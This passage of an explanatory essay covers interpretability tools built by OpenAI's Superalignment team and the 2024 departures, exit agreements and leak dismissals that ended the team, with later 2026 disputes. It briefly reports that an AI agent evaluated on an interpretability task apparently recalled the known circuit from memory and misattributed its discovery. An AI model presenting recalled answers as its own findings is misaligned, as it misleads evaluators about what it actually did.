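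Hanna and colleagues' library handles models with up to 14 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2 small. It uses transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP's output from its input, so their features describe what the MLP computes. A user enters a single prompt, gets a graph, and can change a feature to test whether the graph is right.

The method holds the model's attention patterns fixed so that it can calculate exact connections between features. As a result, the graphs often miss features that matter for attention. This would be a serious limitation for the Mary and John sentence, where the main puzzle is why certain heads attend to Mary. Users could investigate that question directly with the debugger. Some of the influence in a graph may also come from "error nodes", which represent whatever the transcoders failed to reconstruct.

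The number of features is another difficulty. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) looked for circuits of sparse autoencoder latents in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. Each example had between 10,700 and 31,100 candidate latents, even after excluding those that did not differ between the two inputs being compared.

Better features may not be enough to fix this. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* examined a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and calculated about 331 million direct connections between its tokens, positions, features and outputs. Many were side effects of fitting so much into a small space. For example, the largest direct connection from the token "IN" to an output favored "utions", which never followed "IN" in the training data. The researchers could remove the least influential 70% of connections with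 almost no loss of performance, but the remaining helpful connections still seemed to outnumber the model's parameters.

Critics have also questioned whether sparse autoencoders learn as much as their scores suggest. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose encoder or decoder stayed frozen at random values. The frozen versions did only modestly worse at preserving the model's predictions, and trailed by 3–8% in a test of whether small groups of latents could identify known concepts. A version whose decoder could move slightly from its random starting point matched the fully trained autoencoders, and sometimes beat them. Good scores on such tests are therefore weak evidence that latents are meaningful, though the results don't show that trained latents are meaningless. Gao and colleagues had relied partly on similar tests.

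The indirect object task has also become less useful as a test, because an AI agent that "finds" the circuit today may be recalling it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit's main heads, apparently from memory, but wrongly credits Anthropic with the discovery.

Researchers have since shown some renewed interest in neurons. According to *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), Arora and colleagues built circuits for subject–verb agreement out of ordinary MLP neurons, and these were about as sparse and faithful to the model as circuits built from autoencoder latents. The same paper cites work on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in which short descriptions of neurons successfully predicted when they would activate strongly. Explaining neurons directly, as Bills and colleagues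 tried in 2023, may have been a better idea than their scores suggested.

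## Why did people leave, and how did the team end?

William Saunders, who managed the group that built the Transformer Debugger, resigned from OpenAI on 15 February 2024. He had worked there for three years, first on scalable oversight, in a group that trained language models to critique other models' mistakes. He then developed his colleague Nick Cammarata's idea into a method for using language models to explain the features inside other models, and OpenAI promoted him to manager.

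His departure became widely known only in May, when he described his time at OpenAI in a short post on the Alignment Forum. He gave the date he left but no reason. Gizmodo wrote that it was unclear why he had resigned. The post also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he goes by William_S. A reader there asked why he had left but expected no answer, guessing that he was under a nondisclosure agreement.

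### The exit agreements

Saunders later wrote that he received a non-disparagement agreement when he left. Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, revealed the terms in May 2024. As quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, they barred former employees from criticizing OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed.

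OpenAI's leverage was the equity it gave staff as part of their pay, which vested (became theirs) as they worked. People who refused to sign the exit terms, or who signed and then criticized OpenAI, could lose equity that had already vested.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who resigned in April, refused to sign. In a statement quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI #8*, he said OpenAI had made it clear that he would lose his vested equity within 60 days. According to The Decoder, he valued that equity at at least 85% of his family's net worth.

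Altman replied on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so, even if people refused to sign. He said that he hadn't known about the provision and, as Kahn reported, that he was "genuinely embarrassed" by it. OpenAI may well never have taken anyone's equity, but the threat alone could keep people quiet. Altman's claim that he didn't know is harder to accept, because Vox soon published documents with his signature that gave the company broad power over employees' equity. He may have signed them without reading them closely.

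OpenAI then promised to leave vested equity alone and to release former employees from non-disparagement terms that bound only them. Bloomberg confirmed the promise, but a commenter on *OpenAI Fallout*, a LessWrong post, doubted that everyone had received the email. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* noted that few people had publicly confirmed their release. Outsiders couldn't easily check, because anyone still bound by the agreement couldn't say so.

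### What Saunders said later

Saunders began explaining his departure that summer. He said on a podcast that he hadn't wanted to work for "the Titanic of AI", as Tangermann reported in *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth*. In August he spoke on the record to the AI critic Gary Marcus, who wrote in *What former employees of OpenAI are worried about* that Saunders had left because he no longer believed OpenAI would honor its safety commitments.

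Saunders gave his fullest account in an essay that month, *Principles for the AGI Race* (Saunders, 2024). He had seen warning signs in how OpenAI's leaders made decisions about current models, and felt ignored when he proposed changes. His doubts grew as the company drafted its preparedness framework, a set of rules for measuring and responding to dangerous abilities in its models. The first draft left open whether OpenAI would release a system it had rated "Critical", the highest risk level. In the discussion, a senior executive asked Saunders whether he couldn't imagine wanting to release such a system.

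Saunders and several colleagues argued that OpenAI should commit not to release systems rated High or Critical unless it could first reduce the risk. OpenAI made the commitment, and Saunders gave it some credit. But the chief executive would still decide whether a system was safe enough, and could overrule the company's safety advisers. After the November crisis, Saunders trusted neither the old board's ability to govern nor the good faith of OpenAI's leaders.

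He had planned to leave mostly quietly, to avoid making trouble for colleagues who still thought it was worth staying. The exit agreement changed his mind. It helps explain why he became a public critic, but not why he resigned, since he received it on leaving. He also thought it undermined the preparedness framework, because OpenAI could fire a safety adviser who objected to a release, then use the adviser's equity to stop them from telling the public or the government.

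In September, Saunders told a US Senate subcommittee that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed" (*Written Testimony of William Saunders*, 2024). He gave a different reason for his own resignation, saying he had lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI on its own. His explanations over these months are consistent, but he gave all of them after the team had collapsed, which may have affected how he remembered his reasons for leaving.

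Saunders and Kokotajlo also signed an open letter on 4 June, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of its thirteen signers were current or former OpenAI employees, and all four who still worked there signed anonymously. The signers asked AI companies to drop non-disparagement terms covering criticism about risks, set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards and regulators, and support open criticism. They also wanted protection for employees who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

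The last request was the most controversial. Joshua Achiam, who had worked on the Transformer Debugger and was still at OpenAI, objected that it would let safety staff disclose secrets whenever they judged it right. In remarks Zvi quoted, he argued that AI companies had tolerated, and even supported, public warnings from their own staff on the understanding that staff would keep confidential information private. His objection is serious, but it doesn't justify the exit agreements, which also covered criticism that revealed no secrets.

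### The dismissals for leaking

In April 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, citing one person with knowledge of the situation. It was unclear what they were accused of leaking. Aschenbrenner was on the Superalignment team and was an ally of Sutskever. Izmailov had co-written the weak-to-strong paper but was working on reasoning by then. Little else about his case is public.

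Aschenbrenner gave his account in June in Patel's podcast interview *Leopold Aschenbrenner*. He said that in 2023 he had written a memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign spies from stealing its models or research secrets. He shared it with a few colleagues and leaders, most of whom called it helpful. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent the memo to two or so board members. OpenAI's leaders were unhappy that he had done this, and the human resources department gave him an official warning. He said that someone from the department also told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist.

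The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a syndicated New York Times article, links the memo to a breach in early 2023. A hacker copied details of OpenAI's technology from an internal discussion forum, without reaching the systems where the company built its AI. Executives told staff that April, but not the public or the FBI.

The alleged leak was a different document. Aschenbrenner said he had spent a day writing down ideas about the safety and security measures needed on the way to AGI, and had sent them to three outside researchers for feedback. He first removed a reference to a future computing cluster. He said OpenAI researchers shared ideas like this all the time. When he asked what was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028. This seems a weak reason to dismiss him, since in July 2023 the Superalignment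 team had publicly set itself a four-year deadline for solving alignment. But that deadline isn't quite the same as a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

A company lawyer questioned Aschenbrenner before OpenAI found the document. He said the lawyer asked about his views on AGI and security, what he had done during the November crisis, and whether he and the Superalignment team were loyal to the company. He had not signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return, and he said Leike had not either. OpenAI also accused him of not being forthcoming about who had received the document, and objected to his telling outsiders that AGI would become a government project.

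Aschenbrenner said OpenAI told him that the earlier warning over the memo was the reason it fired him instead of just warning him again. Liz Bourgeois, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Times that the company was grateful to him for raising his concerns, but that this "did not lead to his separation". NDTV reported a similar denial, which explicitly covered the issues he had raised with the board.

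These statements are hard to reconcile. OpenAI may have been distinguishing the concerns from the way Aschenbrenner raised them, but it didn't say so. His version is far more detailed, and he admitted he could have been more diplomatic. But it is still one side of an employment dispute, and OpenAI has not published its evidence.

His complaint about security has better support. Saunders told the Senate that for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen OpenAI's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, told the Times that the company had begun investing in security years before ChatGPT. Both could be true, because a company can invest in security for years and still leave serious gaps.

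Aschenbrenner also refused to sign an exit agreement, which cost him equity worth nearly $1 million. Unlike Kokotajlo, he had no vested equity, because OpenAI fired him shortly before any was due to vest. The company was instead offering him equity in exchange for his signature. He thought this might be more defensible than threatening to take away equity that someone already owned.

### The end of the team in May

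Sutskever announced on 14 May that he was leaving, after nearly six months away from work. He wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". Given the exit terms, a friendly farewell from an employee leaving OpenAI that spring is weak evidence of what the person thought.

Leike resigned within hours, with a post that read only "I resigned". Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* dates the resignation to 15 May. Kahn dates it to Friday 17 May, but that was the day Leike explained why he had left. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time, "until we reached a breaking point". *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) also quotes him as saying that "safety culture and processes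 have taken a backseat to shiny products". He complained about the shortage of compute too. Unlike Saunders, Leike gave his reasons within days, so hindsight can't have affected them much.

Bloomberg reported the same day that OpenAI had dissolved the team. According to Kahn, the company told the remaining members that it was reassigning them.

The reports from May 2024 are much better evidence of when the Superalignment team ended than a 2026 article in The Mendocino Voice, which appeared to give a much later date. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified in Musk's lawsuit that she learned at the end of 2024 that her own group, the AGI Readiness Team, was closing. The Mendocino Voice (2026) wrote that she was also told then that the Superalignment team would be disbanded. Either Campbell or the reporter may have confused the two closures, since OpenAI broke up the readiness team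 later in 2024, when its leader left, as *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI* describes.

Press coverage in May often grouped the Superalignment departures with departures from other OpenAI teams. Lawfare, a site about law and national security, identified Kokotajlo and Cullen O'Keefe, who had also quit, as members of OpenAI's governance team. The table shows which teams the best-known departing employees worked on.

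| Person | Group at OpenAI | Departure in 2024 | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | Superalignment | Resigned 15 February | None at first; later, lost faith in OpenAI's decisions about AGI |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Superalignment | Dismissed; reported in April | Leaking, according to OpenAI; he disputes this |
| Pavel Izmailov | Reasoning research, after time on the safety team | Dismissed; reported in April | Alleged leaking |
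| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance | Resigned in April | Lost trust in OpenAI to handle AGI responsibly |
| Ilya Sutskever | Superalignment (co-leader) | Announced 14 May | No criticism of OpenAI |
| Jan Leike | Superalignment (co-leader) | Resigned hours after Sutskever's announcement | Disagreed with leaders about priorities, including safety |

### Where the people and the work went

OpenAI moved the team's work into its wider research organization. John Schulman, another cofounder, took over Leike's responsibilities. By late August he had also left, as had Collin Burns and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who had worked on the weak-to-strong paper, and Steven Bills and Jeffrey Wu, who had worked on the debugger.

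*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported Kokotajlo's estimate that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on AGI safety at the company remained. The estimate included people outside the Superalignment team, and he had already left OpenAI when he made it. He thought people were "individually giving up" rather than leaving as a group. He also said that some former Superalignment staff had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects.

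Altman and Brockman defended the company's approach in their reply to Leike. They wanted a "harmony of safety and capabilities", with safety researchers learning from tests on the models OpenAI was building. Aaron Holmes wrote in The Information that several outside AI safety experts thought separating the team from the rest of research might have been a mistake all along, partly because it could create an us-versus-them dynamic.

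Critics replied that the new structure gave Altman more power. At the end of May, OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee to advise its board, but the committee consisted of four of the board's eight directors, including Altman, who would be helping to review the safety of the company he ran.

The case for spreading out safety researchers is strongest for current models, where a flaw can delay a launch and product teams have a reason to fix it. It is weaker for superalignment, because no current product depends on controlling systems that don't exist yet. Aschenbrenner said OpenAI had made the 20% pledge because something would always seem more urgent than long-term safety research. But a separate team hadn't solved that problem either, since OpenAI's leaders had routinely turned down its requests for extra compute. The team's place in the company probably mattered less than whether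 those leaders would prioritize its work.

Not everyone thought the losses were important. Goldman noted that prominent researchers, including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, thought the danger to humanity was overhyped and AGI was still decades away. OpenAI told Fortune it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

Similar disputes arose in 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it and said the research leaders for each area all reported to its head of safety. In October the company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers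 in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said they had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator it had brought in. OpenAI's accusation resembles the one against Aschenbrenner, but the company has published too little about either case to show whether the causes were similar.
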